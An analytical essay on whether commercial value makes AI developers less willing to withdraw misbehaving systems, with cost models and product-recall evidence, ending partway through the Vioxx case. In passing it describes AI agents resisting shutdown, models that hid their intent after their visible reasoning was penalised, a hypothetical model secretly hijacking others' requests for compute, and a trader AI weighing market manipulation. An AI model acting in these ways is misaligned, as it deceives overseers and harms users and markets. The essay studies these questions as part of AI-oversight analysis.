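# Does commercial value predict how severely developers respond to misbehaving AI?

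## The question and how responses are measured

When an AI system misbehaves after release, its developer can deny the problem, repair the system while it stays in use, return to an earlier version, or withdraw it. Responses vary widely, even within one company. In March 2016 Microsoft launched Tay, an experimental chatbot. *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) described it as a research project. Tay posted racist messages, and Microsoft deactivated it within 24 hours, according to the BBC's *Tay*. In February 2023 the new chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine was wandering off topic and giving rude replies, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. Microsoft left it running and announced in *The new Bing & Edge* a cap of five exchanges per session and 50 per day, which it loosened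 within days.

Commercial value may explain why the responses to Tay, an experiment, and Bing, a commercial search engine, differed. But the two episodes were seven years apart, and one pair of cases cannot separate the effect of commercial value from the effects of everything else that changed in between. Testing whether value predicts how severely developers respond requires many cases, a way to grade the responses, and a clear idea of what the rival explanations predict.

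### Why the answer matters

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes a natural objection to fears about powerful AI agents, that people could simply shut down a misbehaving agent, and the usual reply, that this may be harder than it looks. Much of the work that grew out of this reply concerns agents that might resist shutdown. But the people able to shut a system down may also not want to, because their salaries depend on the revenue it brings in.

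The same doubt weakens any attempt to deter misbehaviour. If a developer warns an AI system that misbehaviour will lead to shutdown or retraining, the warning's effect depends on how often the developer carries it out. *'Hard AI Crime'* (Nerantzi and Sartor, 2024) applies the economic theory of crime to AI agents, defining the expected sanction as the sanction's size multiplied by the probability of enforcement. Its example is an automated trader that can either manipulate a market or trade honestly. Honest trading is worth 2 units. Manipulation is worth 10 if undetected and 8 if detected, and the chance of detection is 20 per cent. The expected value of manipulation is therefore (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × 8) = 9.6, so the trader manipulates. With a sanction of 100 on detection, the expected value falls to (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × −92) = −10.4, so the trader trades honestly.

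This example assumes that the sanction always follows detection. If the enforcer instead follows through in only a share *q* of detected cases, the expected value of manipulation becomes 9.6 − 20*q*, which drops below 2 only when *q* is greater than 0.38. An enforcer who acted in three detected cases out of ten would leave manipulation worth 3.6, and the trader would go back to it. A legislature can make up for inconsistent enforcement by raising the fine. A developer that threatens shutdown has less room to escalate, because permanent deletion is the harshest sanction available and each step towards it costs the developer more, which makes follow-through even less likely. If *q* turns out to be high for demos and low for the models that earn the most, the threat is empty for the most widely used systems.

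All of this assumes that the system can weigh a threat. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that deterrence needs an adversary able to perceive threats and change its behaviour to avoid punishment, and that a highly capable AI outside human control may not be one. In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) examined 18 incidents involving autonomous AI agents and found nothing that corresponds to classical deterrence. The consequences fell on developers, their partners and the victims, never on the system. They also cite an experiment in which penalising the "bad thoughts" in a model's visible reasoning produced models that hid their intent and went on misbehaving, so a threat to retrain may backfire even when the developer carries it out. Withdrawal can still work without deterring the system, because a system that nobody can reach cannot repeat the harm.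 Shutdown depends on a developer who is willing to bear the cost, whether it serves as a threat or only as a safety measure.

### Three explanations and what they predict

Under the *harm explanation*, developers respond more severely to worse harm, however much the system earns. Under the *value explanation*, they respond more mildly to the same harm when the system is more valuable. Under the *attention explanation*, press coverage and public anger determine how severely they respond, and harm and value matter only if they attract attention.

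These views differ most clearly on three kinds of system. A *demo* is a system released for research or publicity that earns little or nothing. A *niche product* serves a small or specialised market and often comes from a company with few other products. A *flagship model* is a general-purpose model on which a large part of its developer's revenue or plans depends.

| | Harmless but embarrassing demo | Harmful niche product | Harmful flagship model |
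|---|---|---|---|
| Harm explanation | Mild | Severe | Severe |
| Value explanation | Severe, since withdrawal costs almost nothing | Severe if value means total revenue; mild if it means share of the firm | Mild |
| Attention explanation | Severe if the ridicule spreads | Mild unless the press takes up the case | Severe while coverage lasts |

The withdrawal of an embarrassing demo is evidence against the harm explanation, but it doesn't show whether low value or public attention led to the withdrawal, because such demos are usually both worthless to their owners and widely mocked. Harmful flagship products are more informative, because the harm and attention explanations predict a severe response and only the value explanation predicts a mild one. Niche products help separate harm from attention if someone has documented a case that newspapers ignored, but such cases are hard to find.

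The value explanation holds that developers respond less severely to the same level of harm when the system is more commercially valuable. It allows that developers also take harm into account. For example, it would be consistent with a developer withdrawing a flagship product after a death, if the same developer would have withdrawn a demo after an insult.

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) raised an early version of this worry in *Deployment corrections*, a framework for handling incidents with advanced AI models. They observe that Microsoft pulled Tay after 16 hours and that Meta pulled Galactica, a language model that produced false statements, after three days. Neither had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it. They feared that companies would become less willing to pull models once many applications relied on them. A shutdown can break customers' software,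 send those customers to competitors and expose the developer to claims under its service contracts, while less cautious rivals keep selling. This was a forecast rather than a finding, and it concerns how much others depend on a model, which is not quite the same as how much revenue the model earns. Cutting off a model that emergency services use could endanger people. A mild response to a model that many products depend on may therefore reflect concern for its users as well as for the developer's income, and outsiders can't easily tell the two motives apart.

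### A scale of severity

*Response severity* means how much a developer takes away from a misbehaving system. The idea of grading it comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who arranged the measures open to a developer after release into five groups: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people may use the model, restrictions on its capabilities or features, bans on certain uses, and shutdown. They also proposed "a scale of response intensity", with a low threshold for gentle measures such as filtering a model's outputs and a high threshold for shutdown. In effect this is the harm explanation turned into advice. What developers actually do is a separate matter, and for that a scale needs seven steps:

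1. **Denial or silence.** The developer disputes the report or does not answer it.
2. **Statement.** The developer apologises, explains or promises to investigate, and changes nothing in the system.
3. **Patch.** The developer adds a fix, a filter or a usage limit while the system stays available.
4. **Feature or user group cut off.** The developer removes one function for everybody, or the whole system for some people.
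5. **Rollback.** The developer replaces the misbehaving version with an earlier one and keeps the product on sale.
6. **Temporary withdrawal.** The developer takes the system offline and later brings it back.
7. **Permanent withdrawal.** The developer takes the system offline for good.

The bottom two steps have no counterpart in *Deployment corrections*, which covers what responsible developers can do and so leaves out denial. They are on the scale because companies do respond in these ways, often enough that Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) gave denial its own category in the taxonomy of reported responses in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien and colleagues also have no separate group for rollback, and they treat an earlier model mainly as a fallback for customers during an outage. Rollback has its own step here because it withdraws one version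 of a product while the product stays available.

Most cases are easy to place. Microsoft's limits on Bing count as a patch because all users kept access to the chatbot but could use it less. OpenAI's blocking of users in Italy counts as cutting off a user group, and O'Brien and colleagues mention it as an existing example of such measures. When a developer takes several steps in turn, each step is dated and the response is graded by the most severe one.

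The steps rank responses by severity, but there is no reason to assume that the gap between a statement and a patch equals the gap between a rollback and a withdrawal, so an average severity of 4.3 would mean very little. The order of the middle steps is also open to dispute, because removing a feature that most customers bought the product for may take away more than a rollback to a version that was nearly as good. The top steps assume that the developer controls access. O'Brien and colleagues limit their framework to models that people reach through the developer's own interface, because restrictions on a model that anyone can download are largely unenforceable. The developer of such a model can stop distributing it, but copies stay in use.

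### Duration, scope and cost

Two responses at the same step can differ enormously, which is why each case needs three further entries.

Measuring duration distinguishes a system taken offline for an hour from one taken offline for a year. It also shows whether a withdrawal was temporary or permanent, which announcements tend to leave unclear. Microsoft said it would bring Tay back "only when we are confident we can better anticipate malicious intent", the BBC reported, but that statement gave no date. The grade should therefore be based on what happened afterwards rather than on the company's initial announcement.

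Scope covers who lost access, and to what. *Deployment corrections* describes one hypothetical incident in which a company limits use of its model for everyone except pre-approved customers in critical services, and another in which it cuts off all customers, including approved ones. A developer may also withdraw a model from the public but keep running it internally, or destroy it. Who acted also matters. If a bank switches off a chatbot that it built on another firm's model, the severe response came from the *deployer*, the organisation that made the system available to users, and the developer may have done nothing.

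Cost to the developer includes revenue lost during an outage, refunds or service credits, customers who leave, and the expense of retraining. It is recorded in a separate column from severity, which measures how much the developer took away. Withdrawing a flagship costs more than withdrawing a demo because the flagship is worth more, so a severity score that included cost would automatically rise with value. That would make the value explanation look false regardless of what developers did.

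### Versions and products

Developers regularly replace the models inside a product such as a chatbot, but the product continues. They can sanction the product and a model separately. A rollback is severe for the model version, which is withdrawn, but mild for the product, which keeps its name, price and most of its customers.

How mild the response is depends on *replaceability*, meaning how easily a developer can replace the misbehaving version and keep serving customers. A company with a good earlier model available can treat the new one harshly. This complicates the value explanation, because a very valuable product may contain a version that is easy to replace. If developers readily retire versions but almost never withdraw products, then value protects only the product, and a threat against a particular model could be credible even at the most commercially minded company.

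But an earlier version is not always a safe substitute. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a model that secretly hijacks other users' requests to gain computing power. The fictional company shuts the model down, cancels planned training runs, and refuses to fall back on any earlier model until it knows whether those models could do the same. When a fault may run through a whole family of models, restricting one version accomplishes little, and the only serious response is to act against the product. Each case therefore needs separate severity grades for the version and the product, where the evidence permits.

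### Grading harm and value

*Harm* needs only three grades, in order of severity: offence, financial or privacy loss, and injury or death. Each entry should also record how many people were affected and whether the harm is established or only alleged, since much of the evidence on serious injuries comes from lawsuits that no court has yet decided. Potential harm should be recorded separately, because if it counted as actual harm, almost any severe response could pass as proportionate. Developers may well respond to a near miss, and O'Brien and colleagues would want them to. In their example, evidence that somebody is using a model to design a dangerous pathogen leads to an emergency meeting and restricted access before anyone falls ill.

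Existing impact scales are a poor fit for this purpose. For example, a scale from Barrett and colleagues, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, classes an event as severe or catastrophic if it causes major financial loss, major damage to an organisation's assets, or loss of life. That scale suits risk managers, but here it would count a company's own losses as harm, and this question requires keeping what the company stands to lose separate from what happened to other people.

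*Commercial value* has three measures, and they can disagree:

- **Absolute revenue** is what the system earns. It is low for a demo, and high for a product among the industry's largest sellers.
- **Share of the firm** is how much of the developer's business depends on the system. A niche product with modest sales can score high if its maker sells nothing else.
- **Expected revenue** is what the developer hopes the system will earn. A system with no sales today can score high if the company has built its plans around it.

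Commercial value can usually be rated only as low, medium or high, because companies seldom publish revenue for a single model. Measuring it in absolute terms or relative to the company can lead to opposite predictions. A start-up whose only product injures someone has little revenue at stake, but its survival depends on that product. Bing's chatbot is hard to rate because most of its value to Microsoft was in future revenue. Microsoft addressed its notice about the new limits to "early previewers", so the service was still on trial.

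## What economic reasoning predicts

Economic reasoning suggests that a system's commercial value protects it from being shut down. A developer that shuts down a system loses money immediately and can measure the loss. Leaving the system running has a downside only if more harm follows, and other people may bear most of that harm. A developer that doesn't want to hurt anyone can therefore still keep a dangerous system running if the system earns enough.

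### Certain costs against uncertain ones

People were already making this argument in 2023, when a petition urged Microsoft to unplug Bing's chatbot and members of an online forum argued over whether it should. One objector said that even a temporary shutdown would hurt Microsoft's reputation, noting that Google's share price had fallen 8 per cent after a minor embarrassment with its own chatbot. Another member replied that this supported the petition. If admitting a flaw is expensive, companies will keep tinkering long after a reasonable outsider would have called for a shutdown, because the cost of stopping is immediate while the risk of catastrophe is abstract and in the future.

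The same member compared Bing's odd behaviour to that of the O-rings, the seals in the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets. The seals had behaved oddly in tests years before one failed in January 1986. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven crew members died. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the decision to launch, called what happened the *normalisation of deviance*, in which an organisation departs from its safety standards, nothing terrible follows, and the departure becomes the new standard. Willison (2025) quotes the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who applies Vaughan's idea to AI. Rehberger argues that companies gradually drop human oversight because "it worked last time", and that they mistake the absence of a successful attack for security.

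On this account, a developer's estimate of the risk can fall without anyone making a greedy decision. Commercial value still matters, because a valuable system stays in service and accumulates uneventful days. A developer that withdraws a demo within hours has no time to get used to its faults.

But uneventful days are also evidence of safety, and the petition's critics had a reasonable case. They thought that the risk of imminent harm from Bing was negligible, that Microsoft could use feedback from the trial to improve the chatbot, and that a false alarm would make people less likely to heed a real one. At least one supporter withdrew their signature. The best reply was that if companies release a long series of systems, each a little riskier than the last, catastrophe will probably come from one whose own risk looked small. Even if the risk stayed at 1 per cent for each release, the chance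 of at least one catastrophe in 50 releases would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent.

People may still have an incentive to deploy an AI system they know could be dangerous, according to AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written mainly by Katja Grace. In one example, a person must either deploy the largest model so far or try to call off the project. They put the chance that this model is the dangerous one at 1 per cent, and they value humanity's future at less than ten times their own career. The expected loss from deploying is then less than a tenth of a career (0.01 × 10), and they would lose much more by calling off the project. If they would lose their whole career, they would stop only if they valued humanity's future at more than a hundred careers. AI Impacts also describes a coordination problem, in which someone who expects others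 to deploy equally dangerous systems anyway will think that holding back achieves even less.

For example, Anthropic tells investors in the prospectus for its planned share sale that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone and that most measures to pace development must cover the whole industry.

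The AI Impacts argument is about deciding whether to deploy a system that might be dangerous. A developer deciding whether to withdraw a system that has already misbehaved has better evidence, so it has less excuse to cite uncertainty, though others may still bear much of the harm. In Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option*, Buck Shlegeris still predicts that companies may keep deploying models they have caught misbehaving.

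### A cost model

A simple model shows how large the harm must be before a severe response pays. Suppose a product earns *R* a day, and its developer expects to lose *L* from further misbehaviour over the next ten days if it does nothing. *L* covers only the developer's own costs, such as compensation, fines and lost customers. It excludes harm already done, which no response can undo.

| Response | Revenue lost over ten days | Share of *L* that remains | Total cost |
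|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100% | *L* |
| Patch | 0.1*R* | 40% | 0.1*R* + 0.4*L* |
| Rollback | 0.2*R* | 5% | 0.2*R* + 0.05*L* |
| Withdrawal | 10*R* | 0% | 10*R* |

The figures are illustrative and don't come from any company's accounts. They are based on the assumptions that patches often fail, that customers hardly mind going back to an earlier version, and that a withdrawn product earns nothing.

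Withdrawal is cheaper than a patch when 10*R* < 0.1*R* + 0.4*L*, or when *L* is greater than 24.75*R*. In its simplest form, the value explanation is that this threshold rises with revenue. A demo earns nothing, so any positive *L* makes withdrawal cheaper. For a product earning $10 million a day, *L* must exceed $247.5 million.

Rollback is cheaper than a patch when 0.2*R* + 0.05*L* < 0.1*R* + 0.4*L*, which requires *L* to exceed only about 0.29*R*, or $2.9 million for the same product. Where rollback is possible, withdrawal has to be cheaper than rollback as well as a patch, so *L* must exceed 196*R*, or $1.96 billion. A patch is cheaper than doing nothing only when *L* exceeds a sixth of a day's revenue, or about $1.7 million for this developer.

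The next table gives the costs for a product that earns $10 million a day, in millions of dollars.

| *L* | Do nothing | Patch | Rollback | Withdrawal | Cheapest response | Cheapest without an earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 2.05 | 100 | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 100 | Patch | Patch |
| 50 | 50 | 21 | 4.5 | 100 | Rollback | Patch |
| 300 | 300 | 121 | 17 | 100 | Rollback | Withdrawal |
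| 3,000 | 3,000 | 1,201 | 152 | 100 | Withdrawal | Withdrawal |

The largest developers earn far more than $10 million a day. OpenAI ended November 2026 with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, or roughly $137 million a day, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Anthropic's was about $81 billion at the end of October, or roughly $222 million a day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). If either company had to choose between patching everything it sells and taking it all offline for ten days, withdrawal would pay only if *L* exceeded about $3.4 billion for OpenAI or $5.5 billion for Anthropic. Withdrawing one model among several would cost much less. Outsiders can also get *R* badly wrong. Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion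 less than previously reported* that OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion lower than earlier reports had put it. The earlier figure would have raised OpenAI's threshold by about $1.4 billion.

All these thresholds follow one rule: a more severe response pays when *L*/*R* exceeds the extra days of revenue it costs, divided by the extra share of harm it prevents. For withdrawal against a patch, that is 9.9/0.4, so the threshold is about 24.8*R*. It falls to about 12.4*R* if the patch is poor and leaves 80 per cent of *L*, and rises to almost 75*R* if customers desert a withdrawn product and the total loss comes to 30 days of revenue.

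### Replaceability can matter more than value

If an incident has an *L* of $50 million and a good earlier version exists, rollback is the cheapest response for any product that earns between about $255,000 and $175 million a day. The cheapest response can therefore be the same for two products even if one earns nearly 700 times as much as the other.

Value matters a great deal when there is no earlier version to return to. The developer should then withdraw a product that earns less than about $2 million a day and patch one that earns somewhat more. The value explanation should therefore hold best for products that have no substitute, such as the first of their kind. It should also hold in the situation O'Brien and colleagues imagined, where a fault runs through a whole family of models, because rollback then removes much less of the harm. If the earlier version leaves 40 per cent of *L*,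 as the patch does, rollback costs more than the patch and removes no more of *L*.

### When harm grows with revenue

So far *L* has been independent of *R*, but a popular product has more chances to misbehave, so *L* may grow with revenue. If *L* is a fixed multiple of revenue, *L* = *kR*, then *R* cancels out of every comparison and value has no effect on the decision. Withdrawal is cheaper than a patch when *k* exceeds 24.75, at any level of revenue.

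Some economic models assume that an AI provider has more accidents as it sells more. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI provider that serves several competing firms, and assumes that accidents rise in proportion to the number of tokens, the small units of text that a language model processes. If the provider also charges by the token, accidents and revenue rise together. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), a simulation, large providers face a heavier penalty. The probability of an incident rises with market share, and the resulting loss of customer satisfaction is multiplied by one plus the square of that share. If a provider grows from 10 to 50 per cent of the market and its incidents also increase fivefold, the multiplier rises from 1.01 to 1.25, so the expected penalty becomes about 6.2 times as large while sales become five times as large.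 Under these assumptions, developers would have more reason to respond severely when the misbehaving AI is more commercially valuable.

These are assumptions that make the models work, and neither source measured how real losses grow. They also fit demos badly. A demo earns nothing, but it can embarrass a company with a lot of other business to protect. Its *L* depends on the size of the company, so *L*/*R* has no upper limit. Developers might treat medium and large products alike and still withdraw demos as soon as they misbehave.

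### Harm that falls on outsiders

*L* includes harm to other people only to the extent that law or publicity makes the developer bear it. Suppose that further misbehaviour would do $1 billion of damage, that the product earns $10 million a day, and that there is no earlier version to go back to. A developer that expects to bear a tenth of the damage has an *L* of $100 million and should patch the product. If it expects to bear three tenths, *L* is $300 million and it should withdraw the product, even though the harm to the victims is the same.

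In Tsoy's economic model, the AI provider bears no accident costs directly. If a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency bears the loss rather than the company that built the model. The provider still has some reason to invest in safety, because firms will pay more for access to a safer model. But it captures only part of that benefit when it negotiates the fee, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole. The same reasoning suggests that a developer will respond too mildly when its deployers bear most of the damage.

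Law can change how much of the harm the developer bears. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on Steven Shavell's economic analysis of accident law, in which liability should fall on whoever can reduce expected harm at the least cost. A party that faces no liability will tend to invest too little in prevention, and providers of defective models are currently difficult to hold liable under product liability law. California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents and penalises those that fail to, but it has created no new liability for harm that AI causes, as *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) points out. A reporting requirement like this can add publicity to *L* without adding compensation.

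Even a large liability won't lead a firm to withdraw a product if withdrawing it doesn't reduce that liability. *Product Recall and Liability* (Hua, 2011) shows that a firm which is equally liable whether or not it recalls a product may recall less often than would be best for society. Ending the firm's liability once it announces a recall may not help, because more customers then return the product, which makes the recall more expensive. This second problem hardly arises for an AI system that runs on the developer's servers, because users have nothing to return.

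A regulator can also rule out the cheaper options, whatever the values of *R* and *L*. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), the European Commission may require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

### Why value might bring harsher treatment

One could reasonably expect developers to act more harshly or quickly when a valuable product misbehaves, because they have more reputation to lose and more staff to fix the problem.

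Evidence from other industries suggests that the reputational stakes are large. Jovanovic's *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation* (2020) estimates that reputation made up about 8.3 per cent of the value of firms in the transport equipment sector between 1978 and 2007. The estimate is based on the fall in a firm's share price when it announces a recall. One earlier study put that loss in value at twelve times the direct costs. If the same share applied to an AI company worth $100 billion, its reputation would be worth $8.3 billion. Protecting 3 per cent of that would justify withdrawing a product that earns $10 million a day rather than patching it.

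Whether reputation favours withdrawal depends on what the public already knows. In Jovanovic's model, the firm can't hide a defect, because every defect is public and the law makes the firm compensate its customers. AI developers often can hide one. When a failure is already in the news, the damage to reputation belongs in *L*, and decisive action may limit it. If nobody outside the company knows, withdrawing the system would reveal the failure, so the damage to reputation counts against withdrawal. The forum member used Google's fall in share price as a reason to leave Bing running, but that fall followed a chatbot's embarrassing failure, not a shutdown, so it is better evidence that misbehaviour hurts a company than that withdrawal does. Commercial value could therefore lead developers to respond more severely to public failures and more mildly to private ones.

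A large repair team can produce a patch sooner, and probably a better one. If the patch leaves only 10 per cent of *L* instead of 40, the value of *L* at which withdrawal becomes cheaper than patching rises from 24.75*R* to 99*R*, and the value for rollback rises from about 0.29*R* to 2*R*. The developer of a valuable product would then respond faster but less severely.

Even the speed of a developer's response is uncertain. *Before It's Too Late* (2021) models how manufacturers time their recalls. A firm considers delay when its profit margin is high relative to the cost of a recall and it suffers more damage through external channels. Such a firm also puts less effort into investigating possible defects. An AI developer in that position might underestimate *L* because it had not investigated thoroughly.

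### How much blame the public assigns

The cost model treats *L* as given, but the reputational part of *L* depends on whom people blame. *Situational crisis communication theory*, developed by Timothy Coombs, who studies how organisations communicate in a crisis, is based on this idea. It first sorts crises by how responsible the public holds the organisation. People see the organisation as a victim when, for example, somebody has tampered with its product. They blame it a little for a technical error and a lot for human error or misconduct. They blame it more if it has had similar crises or treated people badly before.

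Once the organisation has warned and protected those at risk, it should match its response to the level of blame. It can deny that there is a crisis, play down its own responsibility, or apologise and compensate the victims. More generous responses cost more, and Coombs argues they can backfire, because people may infer the problem is worse than they thought. A company that can't afford the recommended response should choose the next best. The theory is mostly about what companies say, which covers only the mildest steps on the severity scale, but the same reasoning could apply to withdrawals. A developer might hesitate to withdraw a flagship model partly because this would look like admitting serious fault.

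Consumers may blame a company less when an AI causes harm. Across eight experiments, Srinivasan and Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, found that consumers reacted less negatively to a brand when an algorithm had made a harmful error than when a person had. Participants thought the algorithm was less capable of intending its actions, so they held it less responsible. This leniency shrank when the algorithm seemed more human, for instance because it had a human name or did an interactive task. Chatbots often have both features, so their developers may not receive much leniency.

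Companies can also encourage doubt about who is responsible for an AI failure. Prahl and Goh (2021) reviewed 23 AI failures, along with company statements and media coverage, and identified an emerging strategy of exploiting that doubt. A developer that can blame the deployer, the user or the unpredictability of the technology may avoid a costly response even when the harm is serious.

Crisis communication theory predicts that a developer will respond more severely to a second similar failure, because the public now sees a pattern and blames the developer more. The normalisation of deviance predicts a milder second response, because the developer has got used to the fault. Which effect is stronger probably depends on publicity, since people can hold past failures against a company only if they have heard about them.

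## Statistical studies of product recalls in other industries

Carmakers and drug companies have dealt with faulty products for decades, and they leave much better records than AI developers do. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) publishes drivers' complaints, its own investigations and every vehicle recall. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received over 2.3 million reports of adverse drug reactions in 2021 (Kim 2023, *Short-termism, Bad News Disclosure, and Public Health*). It also grades drug recalls by danger, with Class I for products that could cause serious health problems or death. Researchers can therefore compare how quickly companies acted on defects of similar severity. With AI, outsiders rarely know when the developer first learned of a fault, how many people it harmed or what the product earned.

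Most of this research measures how long companies leave a defect in place before a recall, not how severe the recall is or how much they give up. According to NHTSA, a manufacturer that recalls a car must fix the defect at no charge to the owner. The owner normally keeps the car, so the recall is closer to a patch than to a withdrawal. Drug recalls range from withdrawing a single mislabelled batch to permanently removing a medicine from the market.

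### Severe car defects take longer to recall

Eilert, Jayachandran and colleagues (2017) found that car companies took longer to issue recalls when the problem was more severe, according to Vath (2017), *Moore School research finds more severe product issues typically delay recalls*. The researchers had expected companies to recall severe defects sooner. The link between severity and delay was weaker for brands known for reliability and stronger for brands with a diverse product range, according to the literature review in Jia (2024), *Management of Product Recall in the Automobile Industry*.

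Jayachandran offered two reasons for the delay: people don't want to admit a serious problem, so information about it is shared poorly within the company, and serious problems take longer to investigate. The first reason fits the value explanation fairly well, since admitting a serious defect is expensive, but the second does not imply a commercial motive.

Jia's results partly support the innocent reason. Jia studied 991 car recalls between 1993 and 2019, controlling for the size of the recall, the severity of the complaints and whether a luxury model was involved. Recalls came an average of about 1,096 days, or three years, after the first complaint, though the first complaint may come long before anyone can tell that a defect exists. Recalls came sooner when the complaints closely matched the defect the company eventually named, and later when the complaints were ambiguous. This delay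 was longer when the complaints described a more severe defect. Uncertainty about the cause probably explains part of what Eilert and colleagues found, but a company that would rather not recall can also use uncertainty as an excuse to keep investigating.

These studies also bear on whether a second failure gets a harsher or milder response than the first. Eilert and colleagues found that severity delayed recalls less when a brand had recently had other severe recalls. Ni and Huang (2017), whose work Jia also reviews, found that companies with more recall experience recalled products sooner after discovering a defect. These findings are closer to what crisis communication theory predicts than to the normalisation of deviance. They aren't a clean test, though, because normalisation applies to faults that nobody has yet treated as failures, and a company that has recalled a product has already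 admitted that something was wrong.

### How much choice managers have

The response to a severe defect in a medical product varies considerably with who runs the company, so severity alone does not determine it. Wowak, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions*, analysed 4,271 recalls of medical products by 92 listed companies between 2002 and 2013. Companies with women on the board announced high-severity recalls 28 days sooner than companies with all-male boards, a 35 per cent reduction, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Female directors are quicker to recall dangerous medical products, study shows*. Those figures imply a wait of about 80 days under an all-male board and 52 under a mixed one.

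As boards added women, companies also made more low-severity recalls, which are the easiest to avoid. The researchers used fixed-effects models to remove stable differences between companies, and they checked for reverse causation, in which companies that already recall quickly appoint more women. The result shows that directors have about a month of leeway even when the defect is dangerous. Commercial value could influence how they use that leeway, but the result doesn't show that money influences recalls.

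An experiment with 167 managers at a large medical device company tested what influences decisions to recall a device. Managers were less likely to recall a device when a physician could detect the defect, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Medical device managers rely on physicians to screen out defects, study suggests*. Jia notes that they were more likely to recall it when they understood the root cause. Both tendencies would favour a mild response to many AI failures, because users can often see that a chatbot is being abusive or talking nonsense, and developers often can't explain why a model misbehaved.

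### Sales, margins and financial pressure

None of these studies tests whether a product's sales or market share changes how its maker treats a defect. The closest is *Before It's Too Late*, which models when manufacturers delay recalls and tests the model with car industry data. In the model, high margins relative to recall costs encourage delay, because the manufacturer keeps earning a margin on each sale, although every extra car sold is another to repair later. Delay is also more attractive when the company notices the defect early, with much of the product's sales still to come. The car data supported the model's implications. This is evidence for the value explanation, but it concerns profit per unit rather than total revenue, and a cheap car that sells in huge numbers may have a thin margin and a very large recall bill.

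Kim examined financial pressure on the company rather than the value of the product. The working paper covers drug companies between 2012 and 2017 and uses a Cox model, which estimates how likely a product that is still on sale is to be recalled at each moment. Kim classed a company as short-termist if it ranked in the top quarter on one of three measures:

- how often it met or beat analysts' profit forecasts by two cents a share or less
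- how widely dispersed its shareholders were
- how often it bought back shares when it would otherwise have narrowly missed a profit target.

Kim then compared companies that made the same drug, so differences between drugs can't explain the results. Controlling for the number and severity of adverse event reports, the short-termist companies were 48 to 77.5 per cent less likely to recall the drug. Kim also found 10 to 48 per cent more adverse event reports at the short-termist companies, although a company that sells more of a drug would collect more reports anyway.

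Over the 60 days after a recall, shares in the fifth of companies slowest to issue recalls did about 13 percentage points worse than shares in the fastest fifth. Eilert and colleagues likewise found that slower recalls brought bigger share price losses. Managers may delay because they are judged on the next quarter's results, even when a prompt recall would be better for shareholders.

Other financial circumstances seem to matter. Xie (2021), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Disclosure Timing*, found that carmakers delayed safety recalls when their debts were about to fall due. Singh (2021), in *Essays on Product Recall Decision and Effect*, found that each additional $417,000 or so a carmaker spent on lobbying was associated with one fewer voluntary recall.

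Ball, Shah and Wowak examined 939 drug recalls at 64 companies, according to the Mendoza College of Business. Where competition was stronger, companies made more recalls for severe defects, over which managers have little choice, and fewer for minor defects, over which they have more. Companies with many rivals may fear that customers who leave during a recall won't come back, so a recall can be costly even for a drug that earns little per sale. This might explain why they made fewer recalls for minor defects, even though generic drugs in crowded markets usually earn thin margins and the simplest value explanation would predict that companies recall them readily.

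Another limitation is that Jia's 991 cases and the 4,271 in the study of company boards are all recalled products. If a product were so valuable that its maker never recalled it, it would be missing from both samples, and so would the strongest protection that value could give. Kim's approach is less exposed to this problem because it starts from adverse event reports.

Research on complete withdrawals has the same limit. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, found a median of six years between the first reported reaction and the first withdrawal, or three years for drugs launched after 1960. They didn't measure sales. Only 43 of the 462 drugs were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 were withdrawn in just one country. The harm a drug can do hardly varies between countries, so something else must explain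 much of that variation, and differences between national regulators are an obvious candidate.

### Vioxx

Merck's painkiller Vioxx, which brought in about $2.5 billion in 2003, is the best-known case of a company permanently withdrawing a best-seller. Over 80 million people took it between its launch in May 1999 and its withdrawal in September 2004, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real-World Data*.

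The first serious warning came from Merck's VIGOR trial, which compared Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen, in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Vioxx roughly halved the rate of serious stomach damage, but more patients taking it had heart attacks. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* recounts that, because the trial had no placebo group, its investigators could suggest that naproxen had protected the heart rather than that Vioxx had harmed it. The FDA received the results in June 2000. They showed heart attacks in 0.5 per cent of patients on Vioxx and 0.1 per cent on naproxen, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*.

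According to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*, in February 2001 the FDA prepared two reports on possible heart problems, but it required only precautions on the label and did not ask for the further safety tests that scientists were urging. A warning about heart attacks and strokes was added to the label in April 2002. This change counts as a patch at most on the severity scale, since the drug stayed on sale unchanged.

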